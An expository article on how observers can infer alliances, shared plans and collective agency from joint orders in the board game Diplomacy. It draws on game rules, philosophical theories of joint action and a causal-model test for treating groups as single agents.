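# Inferring group plans and group agency from joint moves in Diplomacy

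## Diplomacy and the problem of reading group plans from moves

Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and war, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Seven players each command one great power: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia or Turkey. They bargain, write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, then reveal them all at once. A single power is too weak to win without help, so players form alliances. They also have reason to break those alliances later, because only one player can win outright. Alliances have no official standing in the rules, so anyone who wants to know which players are working together has to infer it from what their units do and, in games that allow talk, from what the players tell each other.

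AI researchers have worked on Diplomacy since the 1980s, mostly to build programs that play it well. A smaller body of work studies which players are coordinating, what they are trying to achieve together, and whether a group behaves enough like one agent for an observer to treat it as one. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, take the position of an outside observer and compare the task to that of an agency monitoring a computer network for anomalous behaviour.

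### How the game works

The current official rulebook is Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). The map is divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it controls, so the board never holds more than 34 units. Russia begins with four centres and every other power with three, so the game starts with 22 units and 12 unowned centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins. If nobody does, the survivors can agree to share a draw, or the group can set a limit on turns or hours and rank players by centres.

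Each game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. A turn opens with negotiation, in which players may say anything to anyone, in public or in private. Nothing they say or sign binds them. Every player then writes an *order* for each of their units, which is the instruction for that unit for that turn. The four kinds of order are hold, move, support and convoy (a fleet carries an army across water). All orders take effect at the same time. The only element of chance is the draw that assigns the powers at the start. After that, the position and the orders determine the next position. A *joint action* is the full set of orders given to several units, or by several players, in the same turn.

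Two versions of the game matter for research. In *full-press* play, players can exchange private messages before they issue orders (*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, 2026). *No-press* play, which players also call Gunboat Diplomacy, forbids messages. Dharna, Lu and colleagues note in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that players in this version have to infer one another's intentions from manoeuvres on the board.

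All units have the same strength, and only one can occupy a province. When two equal forces try to enter the same province, neither gets in, which players call a standoff or a bounce. An attacker therefore needs support to drive out a defender. In *The Roots of Diplomacy*, the game's designer, Allan Calhamer, traces these tactics to a Napoleonic principle, "unite to fight, separate to live". The limit of one piece per space keeps units apart, and support orders combine their force.

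A supporting unit gives up its own move to add one to the strength of another unit's attack or defence. It must be able to move into the province where its help applies, but it does not have to be next to the unit it helps. The order must also match what the other unit does. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support is wasted. The two units may belong to different players, in which case the order is a *cross-power support*. The supporting player does not need the other player's consent.

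An attack on the supporting unit cuts the support, even if the attack fails. However, an attack from the province into which the support is going cuts it only by dislodging the supporting unit, that is, by driving it out of its province. A country's units cannot dislodge one another or cut one another's support. In rare cases, another rule limits which supports an army arriving by convoy can cut.

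### A supported attack on Holland

Suppose a French army is in Belgium, an English fleet is in the North Sea, and German armies are in Holland and the Ruhr. Belgium, Holland and the North Sea all border one another, and the Ruhr borders both Belgium and Holland. England orders its fleet to move to Holland, and France orders its army to support that move. If the German army in Holland simply holds, the fleet takes the province with a strength of two against one, but other German orders could change the outcome.

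| German orders | Strength at Holland | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holland holds; Ruhr takes no part | 2 against 1 | The fleet takes Holland; the German army must retreat or disband |
| Holland holds; Ruhr attacks Belgium | 1 against 1 | The attack cuts the French support; no unit moves |
| Holland holds; Ruhr supports Holland | 2 against 2 | No unit moves |
| Holland attacks Belgium alone | 2 against 1 | The French support stands, because the attack comes from Holland itself; the fleet takes Holland |
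| Holland attacks Belgium with support from the Ruhr | 1 against 0 | The German army drives the French army out of Belgium; the fleet enters an empty Holland |

When the army in the Ruhr attacks Belgium, all four units end the turn where they began, just as they would if they had all held. An observer who saw only the positions would miss that England and France had tried to take Holland together. Research on coordination in Diplomacy therefore depends on the order record, which includes failed attempts as well as successful ones.

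Even the order record does not show the players' *intentions*, meaning what a player or group plans to do and why. The French support order reads the same whether France wants to weaken Germany, repay an English favour, or draw the English fleet out of the North Sea before attacking England.

### The size of the game and its use in research

An observer cannot solve this problem by listing everything the players might have done. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of legal joint actions in a turn by replaying 21,831 no-press games between humans. On the first turn, 22 units with about ten legal orders each allow roughly 10^22 combinations. The median over all movement turns was 10^45.8 and the largest was 10^64.3, hence the usual statement that a turn offers between 10^21 and 10^64 joint actions.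 Chess offers fewer than 100 legal moves in a turn. The number grows partly because players gain units and partly because units that are close together have more ways to support one another. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which presents a language-model agent for the no-press game, gives a typical figure of about 26 possible orders per unit. Thirty-four such units would give about 10^48 combinations, so the largest count must come from positions where the average unit has far more than 26 possible orders.

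These numbers overstate the variety of outcomes. Anthony and colleagues point out that many combinations lead to the same position, because a support has no effect if the unit it names goes elsewhere, if nobody opposes the move, or if an attack cuts it. Plans are still hard to infer because an exact joint action from the middle of one game almost never recurs in another. Methods have to break joint actions into smaller pieces, such as pairs of orders, or model how players choose.

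Researchers accept this difficulty because Diplomacy combines features that are hard to find together elsewhere. Much of the earlier work on game-playing programs dealt with two-sided contests, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so cooperation has no place. Poker has many players, but they often fold until only two remain, and its rules prohibit collusion. In Diplomacy, alliances are essential, and players choose their own. Online play also leaves a large machine-readable record of orders and, in full-press games, of the messages that preceded them. Researchers still use the game to study current language models. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models trained on full-press play, lists among its hypotheses that agents increasingly build coalitions around shared enemies during training.

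*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which introduces a simpler game of conquest, argues that Diplomacy is so complex that planning skill matters more than how well agents coordinate. If so, a joint attack may fail only because one partner misread the board. This objection applies more to research that grades an agent's ability to cooperate than to research that asks who was trying to cooperate with whom, because even a clumsy attempt appears in the orders.

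### Four explanations of the same orders

The English move and the French support fit together exactly. At least four explanations could account for that.

One person may control both powers, as in the official two-player rules, where one player commands England, France and Russia and the other commands Austria, Germany and Turkey. Two separate players may have made an agreement, or they may have parallel interests without one. For example, France may want Germany weaker, see that the English fleet is likely to go for Holland, and support the move without being asked. Finally, the moves may match by chance. A player can write the wrong order by mistake, and the rulebook requires the unit to carry it out if it is legal.

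A single turn is not enough to determine which explanation is correct. For each pair of explanations, the table lists a further observation that would help distinguish them.

| Explanations | What to look for |
|---|---|
| One controller or an agreement | A turn on which England would gain more than France would lose. A controller gives up French centres for English ones; a separate French player wants something in return, or refuses |
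| One controller or parallel interests | A turn on which a German loss does nothing for France. A controller still sends the support; a self-interested France uses the army elsewhere |
| One controller or chance | Many more turns. Under one controller, the orders of the two powers keep fitting together across all their units |
| An agreement or parallel interests | Messages that settle the move beforehand. Without messages, a support that costs France something and that England later repays, or a French reprisal when England fails to do its part |
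| An agreement or chance | Messages that name the move, or a run of matching orders |
| Parallel interests or chance | The same two powers after their interests have diverged. Matching supports become rarer if interest produced them, and stay as frequent as before if chance did |

Chance is the easiest of the four to quantify. If the French army chose at random among 26 orders, it would pick the one support that fits the English move about once in 26 tries, and would do so three turns in a row about once in 17,576. A run of matches between the same two powers is therefore strong evidence against chance. A single match on a crowded board is much weaker evidence, because so many pairs of units could have produced one.

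Parallel interests are harder to rule out. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, a study of how alliances break down in online games, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) treat a support order between players as "unequivocal evidence of friendship". An example in the rulebook gives reason to doubt this for any single order. Austria orders two armies into Budapest so that they block each other, which keeps the province empty and lets two units guard three provinces. Russia then supports one of the armies, which moves in and ruins the arrangement, although the order looks like help. The relationships that Niculae and colleagues go on to analyse are stronger evidence of friendship, since they require at least two consecutive and reciprocated acts of support over at least three seasons. The study also notes that two players who move into the same empty province look like rivals, but allies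 sometimes arrange such a bounce to keep the province unoccupied.

Some supports are mainly messages. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full-press game. Zijlstra was playing Austria in a no-press game, and Diplodocus, Meta's no-press program, was playing Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which is normally an act of war, but then repeatedly supported Austrian units in place for no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together, began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. This is one player's recollection of one game, but an observer who counted supports would have recorded an alliance growing stronger until the turn Diplodocus attacked.

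Language models complicate the idea of a single controller. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China, in which seven separate instances of Claude Opus 4.6 each play one state under its own persona. No single player gives all the orders, but two instances might give matching orders without agreeing to, because they reason alike. That case falls somewhere between common control and parallel interests.

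Experiments with language models can collect evidence that human games rarely provide. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model is asked, after negotiating and before writing orders, to record the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. For the attack on Holland, a note like this from the model playing France would help to distinguish an agreement from parallel interests, although it would still be the model's own account of itself. France's orders would then show whether it did what it said it would.

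Where no such statement exists, the observer can use *inverse planning*, which means inferring goals or plans from how likely each would make the observed actions. A French plan to weaken Germany would make the support in Belgium likely, but so would a French promise to England. The method can distinguish the two explanations only on turns where they would lead to different orders.

### Units, coalitions and collective agents

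The same kind of question arises at three levels, which differ in how well a researcher can check the answer. The *ground truth* is the known correct answer used to check an inference.

At the lowest level, the group is the set of units that one player commands. An observer who sees only the orders, without the owners' names, can try to infer which units share a commander. The game record names every unit's owner, so each inference can be checked. Memarian, Touzel and colleagues (2022) used human games this way in *Summarizing Societies* to test a form of *agent abstraction*, which means replacing many low-level actors with fewer high-level ones without losing what matters for prediction or choice.

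The next level concerns the *coalition*, a set of players who coordinate some of their orders in a given turn. A coalition that lasts for several turns is an *alliance*. The *coalition structure* is who has agreed what with whom at a given moment. Kulkarni and colleagues draw it as a graph with a point for each player and a line for each agreement. They define an agreement as one unit from each of two players and an order for each unit, so the deal over Holland would pair the French army's support with the English fleet's move. Two players can have several agreements at once. A player can also promise the same unit to different partners. For example, France may have told Germany that the army in Belgium would stay out of the fight.

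Ground truth for coalitions is only partial. The orders show whether a player did what an agreement required, but the agreement is private, so someone has to read the messages and judge whether a vague exchange amounted to a deal. Kulkarni and colleagues labelled five of their 140 full-press games by hand. No-press games have no messages to label.

The highest level concerns the coalition as a *collective agent*, a group whose joint actions are well predicted by treating it as one agent with its own goal. England and France might qualify if their orders over several years made more sense as the moves of a single power trying to destroy Germany than as the moves of two powers that each wanted 18 centres. Game records don't show whether a coalition is a collective agent, because the rules give coalitions no centres or score. Players can share a result, but not as a coalition. Every survivor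 shares a draw, including those outside the coalition, and in games with a limit on turns or hours, the players who tie for the most centres share the victory whether or not they worked together. Asking the players wouldn't be enough either, since both could sincerely name the same target while each planned to be the one who profited from its fall. A researcher can therefore only test whether assuming a single agent predicts the group's orders better than modelling its members separately.

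## When a set of players counts as one agent

People often speak of a group as though it were a single agent, saying that a country wants a province, a company has a strategy, or England and France are hunting Germany. Some philosophers hold that such statements are true only if the members' thoughts are connected in the right way. Others look only at behaviour and accept such statements if they help predict what the group will do.

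Suppose that, before the spring orders, England and France agree on two steps and nothing beyond them. In the spring, the French army in Belgium supports the English fleet's move from the North Sea to Holland. In the fall, the fleet supports the army in Belgium, in case Germany attacks it. Each player still hopes to win the game alone.

### Shared intentions

Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that people act together by using much the same ability that lets one person carry out a plan over time. Suppose two people intend to travel to Boston together. Bratman gives five conditions that are jointly enough to make this a shared intention, and leaves open whether people can share an intention without them:

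- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which excludes throwing the other person into the trunk of the car.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

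England and France can meet all five conditions when they make their pact. Each intends the whole exchange and counts on the other to take part willingly. Their orders must fit together for either support to work. England will drop its fall support if France fails to deliver in the spring. If both players are sincere, negotiation brings all this into the open. Each hopes to win alone, but Bratman allows partners to have different reasons for taking part.

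The pact is weaker after the spring turn, because by then England has Holland and France has nothing left under the pact to withhold. England needs some other reason to keep its word, such as the hope of another deal.

A further difficulty is that orders are secret and simultaneous, so players can't respond to each other while carrying out a turn. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, discuss a distinction from Bratman's earlier work between shared cooperative activity and "pre-packaged cooperation", in which people settle their parts in advance and then carry them out without further interaction. A single turn of Diplomacy is pre-packaged in this sense once the players stop talking. Shared cooperative activity requires partners to respond to each other as they act, as duet singers do, and to be willing to help in at least some circumstances if a new problem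 comes up. The pact gives England one chance to respond and help in this way. If a German attack cuts the French support in the spring, the fleet stays in the North Sea, from which it can still support Belgium in the fall. If England sent that support anyway, it would show the willingness Bratman describes.

Bratman's requirement that plans fit together also needs some qualification for competitive games, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Two tennis players intend to play a match together, but neither intends the other's best shots to succeed. Allies' plans in Diplomacy fit together in one part of the board and clash in another. England and France therefore share an intention to exchange two supports, but not an intention about the game as a whole.

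### Joint commitments

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks acting together involves something that personal intentions cannot supply. Suppose Marta and José are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops. Marta has the standing to demand that he go on, but a bystander does not. José also needs her agreement to drop out without fault. This is true even if neither privately wants to reach the bank. Marta might plan to start a quarrel halfway, and José might plan to complain about his knee. In Gilbert's view, getting to the bank is still their collective goal.

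Gilbert explains this by saying that the two have made a *joint commitment*. Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other, and both know it. They are then committed to endorse the goal "as a body", which means that their combined actions should resemble those of a single person who has adopted it. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, unless they have a special understanding that allows it. The resulting obligations need not be moral. Two people who agree to commit a crime owe each other their parts in it, in Gilbert's sense, although morally they should not carry them out.

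The two-turn pact meets this standard as soon as both players sincerely agree to it. The rules set no penalty for breaking a deal, but a joint commitment does not depend on penalties. The players' shared understanding of what a deal in Diplomacy commits them to might still weaken the pact. Gilbert describes Patty and Fred, who meet on Fifth Avenue and walk together for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. If both players regard every deal in the game this way, England can withdraw its fall support without wronging France.

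Bratman replies that obligations often accompany shared intentions but are not essential to them. He imagines a string quartet whose members have been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe one another nothing. They can still play together, coordinating through their intentions and plans. Diplomacy players who expect to be betrayed resemble this quartet. Bratman's account fits their alliances more easily than Gilbert's, although a player who protests at a betrayal behaves as Gilbert would predict.

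### Team reasoning

Gold and Sugden argue that philosophers have paid too much attention to intentions and too little to the reasoning behind them. They illustrate the problem with Hawk-Dove, a game in which two players contest a resource. Two doves share it and get 2 each. A hawk takes everything from a dove, so the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight and get −5 each. Suppose both players know that one of them almost always plays hawk and the other almost always plays dove. Each choice is then the best reply to the other, which makes the pair of choices a *Nash equilibrium*.

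Each player in this example intends to do their own part, expects the other to do theirs, and knows that the other does the same. Gold and Sugden argue that the basic conditions in Bratman's account seem to count this as a shared intention, although nobody is cooperating. Bratman's further conditions, such as a willingness to help, would exclude it. Gold and Sugden object that these conditions rely on an intuitive idea of cooperation, which is what the theory is meant to explain. A similar pattern could arise in Diplomacy if a strong England always claimed a disputed province and a weak France always stayed out of it. Their orders would fit together every turn without any joint aim.

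In *team reasoning*, a player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" The player reasons from four premises: the player belongs to a group, everyone in it identifies with the group (thinks of it as a single unit of agency), everyone wants to maximize the group's payoff, and one combination of actions does this better than any other. If the last three premises are common knowledge, the player concludes that they should do their part of that combination. Gold and Sugden call the resulting intentions collective because the reasoning that leads to them has to refer to the group.

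The game of Hi-Lo shows what team reasoning adds. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without consulting. If both choose high, they get 2 each; if both choose low, they get 1 each; and if they differ, they get nothing. High seems the obvious choice, and in an experiment that Gold and Sugden cite, 54 of 56 students chose it in each of two versions. But standard game theory cannot derive that choice from the players' rationality alone, because low is the best reply to low just as high is the best reply to high. Team reasoning leads directly to high because the pair does best when both players choose it.

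The two-turn pact fails Gold and Sugden's test if it is an ordinary bargain. England then supports Belgium because it expects to gain from keeping the deal, not because the order is its part in what is best for England and France together. The pact would pass if, for those two turns, both players thought of themselves as one team and chose the orders that were best for the team. The table shows how the three accounts apply to some variants of the pact.

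| Variant | Bratman | Gilbert | Gold and Sugden |
|---|---|---|---|
| After agreeing, each player secretly decides to break the pact in the fall | No shared intention, since neither intends the whole exchange | The collective goal stands until both give it up | No collective intention, if each decides by its own gain |
| The players send no messages, but each has learned to expect the other's support | A shared intention only if their intentions interlock and each can tell that they do | A joint commitment only if their earlier orders openly expressed readiness for one | No collective intention, if each merely gives its best reply |
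| Both players openly agree to choose whatever is best for the pair | A shared intention | A joint commitment | A collective intention, if they really reason that way |

In all three variants, the spring orders could be the same as in the original pact, and in the last two, the fall orders could be too.

### Groups with judgements of their own

Christian List and Philip Pettit's standard for group agency suits companies and courts better than pacts. As Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) summarise it in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The members need not share the group's beliefs or desires. Gold and Sugden add that Pettit expects an agent to take steps to keep its judgements consistent. By that definition, two strangers who push a car together do not form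 an agent.

Consistency is harder for a group than it looks. Suppose England, France and Italy agree to attack Germany if and only if Russia will also attack Germany and Turkey will leave Italy alone. They vote on each question.

| | Will Russia attack Germany? | Will Turkey leave Italy alone? | Should the coalition attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | No |
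| Italy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each player is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for an attack, and a majority also rejects the attack. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses it alongside the question of group minds. The coalition could avoid the contradiction by voting only on Russia and Turkey and letting those votes decide whether to attack. It would then attack Germany although two of its three members thought it should not, and in that sense it would have a judgement of its own.

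The two-turn pact fails this test because it has no such procedure. It consists of two promised supports, and if Germany does something unexpected, the players have to bargain again. A long alliance could come closer to passing if its members had a settled way of choosing joint plans and followed the result even when they disagreed with it.

### Agents made of other agents

An observer can describe a system by its physics, by its design, or as something with beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the third approach the *intentional stance*. Applying it to a group does not depend on what the members think or how they decide. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan interviews an AI alignment researcher whose working definition of an agent is a system for which the intentional description is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter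 than a physical description of the cat.

By this standard, the pact is at best a marginal case. "England and France are working together against Germany" is a short description, and it would lead an observer to expect the French support in the spring. But the pact covers only two units for two turns, so there is little behaviour to summarise. "Each power is taking what it can get" describes the same orders about equally well. If an alliance lasted ten game years, the one-agent description would have far more behaviour to explain.

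Kulveit wants a theory in which a group and its members are agents at the same time. His research group set out the problem in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*. Game theory covers what the post calls horizontal relations, such as those between two people or two countries, but there is no equally good theory of the vertical relation between a composite agent and its parts. Social choice theory, the study of voting and similar procedures, covers only how members' preferences produce a collective result. Models of markets and traders cover how the group and its members influence each other, but allow too few kinds of interaction.

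Kulveit uses a cult as an example of what existing theories miss. Its members approve of what they do, so their preferences agree with the group's. Yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, and it is hard to express that loss as a conflict between utility functions. Something similar might happen in Diplomacy if France supported English advances for so long that it could no longer refuse. French and English orders would fit together better each year while France became less of an independent player.

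Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, responded to Kulveit with a deliberately simple model. An observer may attribute a belief and a goal to an agent if the agent's decision is the single best way to achieve that goal given that belief. The observer can apply the same rule to a group by treating the members' decisions as one decision and everyone else as part of the world.

Kosoy illustrates the model with two players who each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, as in matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If both flip, each choice makes sense individually as long as the player believes the opponent would anticipate a fixed choice and beat it. As a pair, however, they produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time. They could have used fixed choices to guarantee whichever result a joint goal ranked highest,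 so no joint goal makes two coin flips the single best decision. If one chooses heads and the other tails, their choices fit the joint goal of getting exactly that result.

The model thus separates individual intent from collective intent. An English fleet and a French army that keep guessing where the other will strike can each be playing sensibly, even though their random choices serve no joint purpose. But almost any fixed pair of choices passes as collective intent, including the fixed orders of two powers at war, because the observer is free to choose a goal that fits the result. A stricter test has to examine how the group's choices change with its circumstances.

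### A causal test for collective agents

Jørgensen and colleagues provide a test that compares a detailed model, in which the group's members are separate, with a simpler one, in which the group is a single agent. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model is accurate and the agent in it behaves rationally.

Both models are *causal games*, which are diagrams of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. In Diplomacy, the position affects the orders, which affect the next position. Jørgensen and colleagues add a second layer for *mechanisms*, the rules that produce what happens. The mechanism behind a decision is the player's strategy, and the one behind a payoff is the scoring rule. Mechanisms can depend on one another. For example, England and France may each choose a strategy in light of the other's. A *solution* is a set of mechanisms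 that are consistent with one another.

A game may have several solutions. Suppose England and France can take Holland only if one moves in and the other supports, and each would rather be the one who moves. The player who moves gets 2 and the player who supports gets 1, but both get nothing if they both try to move or both support. Jørgensen and colleagues work through a game with these payoffs, in which a couple choose between the opera and a football match. It has three solutions in which each player gives a best reply to the other. In Diplomacy terms, England moves and France supports, or France moves and England supports, or each tries to move with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise supports. In the last case, they take Holland only four times in nine.

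**Rationality relations.** A *rationality relation* specifies which strategies would be rational for an agent with a given utility function, for every possible setting of the other mechanisms. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The main example is the best response. Strategy *s* is a best response to circumstances *c* if no alternative *s′* has a higher expected utility:

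E[U | *s*, *c*] ≥ E[U | *s′*, *c*] for every *s′*

Something is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility function, if its strategy is rational by that relation and utility function in all circumstances, including those that never arise.

**The problem of constant utility.** Anything counts as an agent if its utility function can give every outcome the same value. If all outcomes are worth 5, every strategy has an expected utility of 5, so every strategy is a best response. Even a player who ordered units at random would qualify. Because this description fits any behaviour, it doesn't help predict what the player will do. Jørgensen and colleagues connect this to a known result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The result is that behaviour is generally consistent with more than one utility function. Inverse planning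 in Diplomacy faces the same difficulty.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but not constant utility, because a player who reacts arbitrarily to every change still gives a best response to a constant utility of 5. To learn something about a coalition, a researcher has to propose a utility function that rules out some orders, and should do so before looking at the results.

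The next step is to link the detailed model of the members to the simpler model of the group. Each variable in the simpler model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, and no detailed variable belongs to two simple ones. For example, English orders and French orders might become one variable, the pair's joint orders. Some details, such as private messages, can be left out. A mapping τ translates what happens in the detailed model into the terms of the simpler one, and a second mapping, ω, translates interventions, which are deliberate changes to the mechanisms.

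The two models must then agree about the effects of every intervention that has a translation:

P[τ(V) | *y*] = P′[V′ | ω(*y*)]

On the left, the researcher makes change *y* in the detailed game and summarises the result. On the right, the researcher translates the change first and then makes it in the one-agent game. Both routes must give the same probabilities, including when the researcher changes nothing. If a game has several solutions, the sets of probabilities from the two games must match. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible change to the one-agent game corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

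A common goal is not enough to meet this requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the payoffs of Hi-Lo, in which two agents share a utility of 2 if both choose one option, 1 if both choose the other, and 0 if they differ. If each agent gives a best reply to the other, both can get stuck on the worse option. A single agent making both choices would always take the better one. The detailed model therefore has two solutions and the one-agent model has one, so the pair is not a collective agent. The two models agree if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to it. They would also agree under team reasoning, which selects the better option for the pair.

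### An agent whose parts have other goals

Conversely, a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic aims for an accurate one, so the system as a whole pursues reward although neither part does.

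In the simplest version, there are two actions and two possible states. Suppose the reward arrives with a probability of 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 a quarter of the time, and action 1 does so three-quarters of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.35 for action 0 (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) and 0.65 for action 1, and the actor picks action 1. If a researcher swaps the effects of the two actions, the predictions swap too, and the actor picks action 0. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice in both cases.

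Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for every setting of these probabilities. The one-agent model leaves out the critic and is still accurate, so the system as a whole is an agent that maximises reward. This explains why the system acts as if it had a reason to influence the state of the world, even though standard methods for analysing incentives suggest that neither the actor nor the critic has one. The match depends on the critic updating its predictions when the world changes. If the critic kept its old predictions, the actor would keep choosing action 1 after the swap.

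The same paper's first result gives conditions that rule out collective agency. A group is not a non-trivial agent if its members' strategies are fixed, so that they never respond to changes in other mechanisms, and if the one-agent model is a strong abstraction and preserves every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends. This means that a group cannot adapt if its members never do, provided the one-agent model does not hide differences in what the members can see.

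For example, two Diplomacy programs might each look up their orders in a fixed table of positions. They could support each other perfectly because one programmer wrote both tables. But if neither table changes when the scoring or an opponent's strategy changes, the pair does not count as a non-trivial collective agent. Language models are harder to classify because their weights usually stay the same throughout a game, but they can respond to new instructions. A researcher has to decide whether those instructions are inputs to a fixed strategy or changes to the strategy itself, and whether the models count as a collective agent can depend on that choice.

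### Countries as agents in a voting simulation

Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and suffer from the world total. Citizen *i* of country *c* has the utility function

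U = *a q* − *b q*² − *d Q*²

where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from one citizen to the next. The simpler model replaces each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility function has the same form.

The interventions lowered individual citizens' values of *a*, as a tax or a public campaign might. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to translate these changes into a change in the country's utility function, then tested it on another 500. They compared its predictions of pollution with a baseline that always predicted the result without any intervention. The errors below are mean absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

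| How each country decides | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG): payments make it worthwhile to report preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

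The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew beforehand that an exact one-agent model existed. The median vote result is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a one-agent model would work. The model predicted the countries' responses well, although most citizens did not get the pollution level they wanted.

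Under a random dictator, the one-agent model did worse than the baseline. Each country follows one citizen's preferences at a time, so it resembles an agent whose goal keeps changing. The model could fit an alliance poorly for the same reason, if the alliance's plans depended on which partner won the latest argument. However, the simulation tried only one form of utility function and assumed that interventions affected only part of it, so a different one-agent model might still work.

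### Applying the test to England and France

To test a French-English coalition, a researcher would start with a detailed model in which all seven players have their own strategies and goals. A simpler model would combine England and France into one player who orders both powers' units and has a definite goal, such as the highest combined number of supply centres. The researcher would then make changes that a single agent and two separate players should respond to differently. One is to set up a position where France can lose a centre so that England gains two, a sacrifice that would reveal a single controller. The table gives three more.

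| Intervention | One agent | Two separate players |
|---|---|---|
| Make Germany defend its western border more heavily | Both powers redeploy to get the highest total, even if one of them gains nothing | Each protects its own prospects first |
| Reward France for holding Belgium, whatever happens elsewhere | English and French orders both change to suit the new joint goal | France changes its orders, and England helps only if that serves England |
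| Offer England an undefended French centre | The pair ignores it, because the total would stay the same | England may take it |

The two-turn pact would probably fail the test if the researcher set up the sacrifice or offered England a French centre. It might pass a narrower test that covered only the two promised supports and changes in what Germany does. Researchers therefore have to state the period, goal and interventions that their verdict on a coalition covers.

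The test cannot cover some changes. If the researcher forces a new strategy on England alone, the one-agent model may have no corresponding change, because it contains only a joint strategy for both powers. The same is true of blocking private messages if the model leaves them out. Blocking messages would still be a useful experiment, because it might disrupt coordination between two partners but not the play of one person who controlled both powers and had no need for messages.

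An observer who has only records of finished games cannot make these interventions. The observer can still use a Bayesian method to compare possible teams by how probable each makes the observed orders, but must rely on whatever variation the games happened to contain. With artificial players, a researcher can intervene by copying a game at a chosen position, changing one thing, and letting the players continue. The players may choose differently each time, so the researcher must run each version many times.

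The one-agent model should also have to beat a stronger baseline than the one in the voting simulation, namely a model of two separate players who know they have a deal. A baseline that always predicts the same result is easy to beat in Diplomacy, because any sensible player responds to threats.

The theory also assumes that strategies have settled into a solution, but players mid-game are still adjusting to one another. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest looser rationality relations for agents that are only approximately rational. For large games, they propose treating whole strategies as single moves in a smaller game. This would help with Diplomacy, where nobody can check every joint action, but whether a set of players counts as one agent would then depend on which strategies the researcher included.

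### What the behavioural view leaves out

Jørgensen and colleagues define agency by rational, goal-driven behaviour because that definition can apply to people, companies and machines. They do not claim that such behaviour is all there is to agency. Philosophers who require shared mental states would say that the definition misses what makes an action joint. In an example Bratman borrows from Gilbert, strangers on a crowded sidewalk constantly adjust to one another and avoid collisions, but they are not walking together.

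Gold and Sugden give a sharper example, in which two pairs of Hi-Lo players behave identically, with everyone choosing high. In the first pair, each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option, so high has the better expected payoff. In the second, each player reasons as a member of a team, and only this pair has a collective intention. Interventions can sometimes distinguish such cases. An individual reasoner should switch to low once they think the other player is more than two-thirds likely to choose it, while a team reasoner should stay with high as long as they trust the other to reason as part of the team.

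Interventions also help with a problem for theories based on intentions. The preprint *Joint Guidance* describes two climbers who plan to lean back over a cliff at the same moment. The prospect frightens them so much that both faint, fall into the correct position and descend exactly as planned. Their shared intention caused the result, but they did not control it. The preprint concludes that joint action also requires a capacity to guide what the group does as it happens. Someone watching one descent might not see the difference, but changing the conditions would reveal it, because unconscious climbers cannot adjust.

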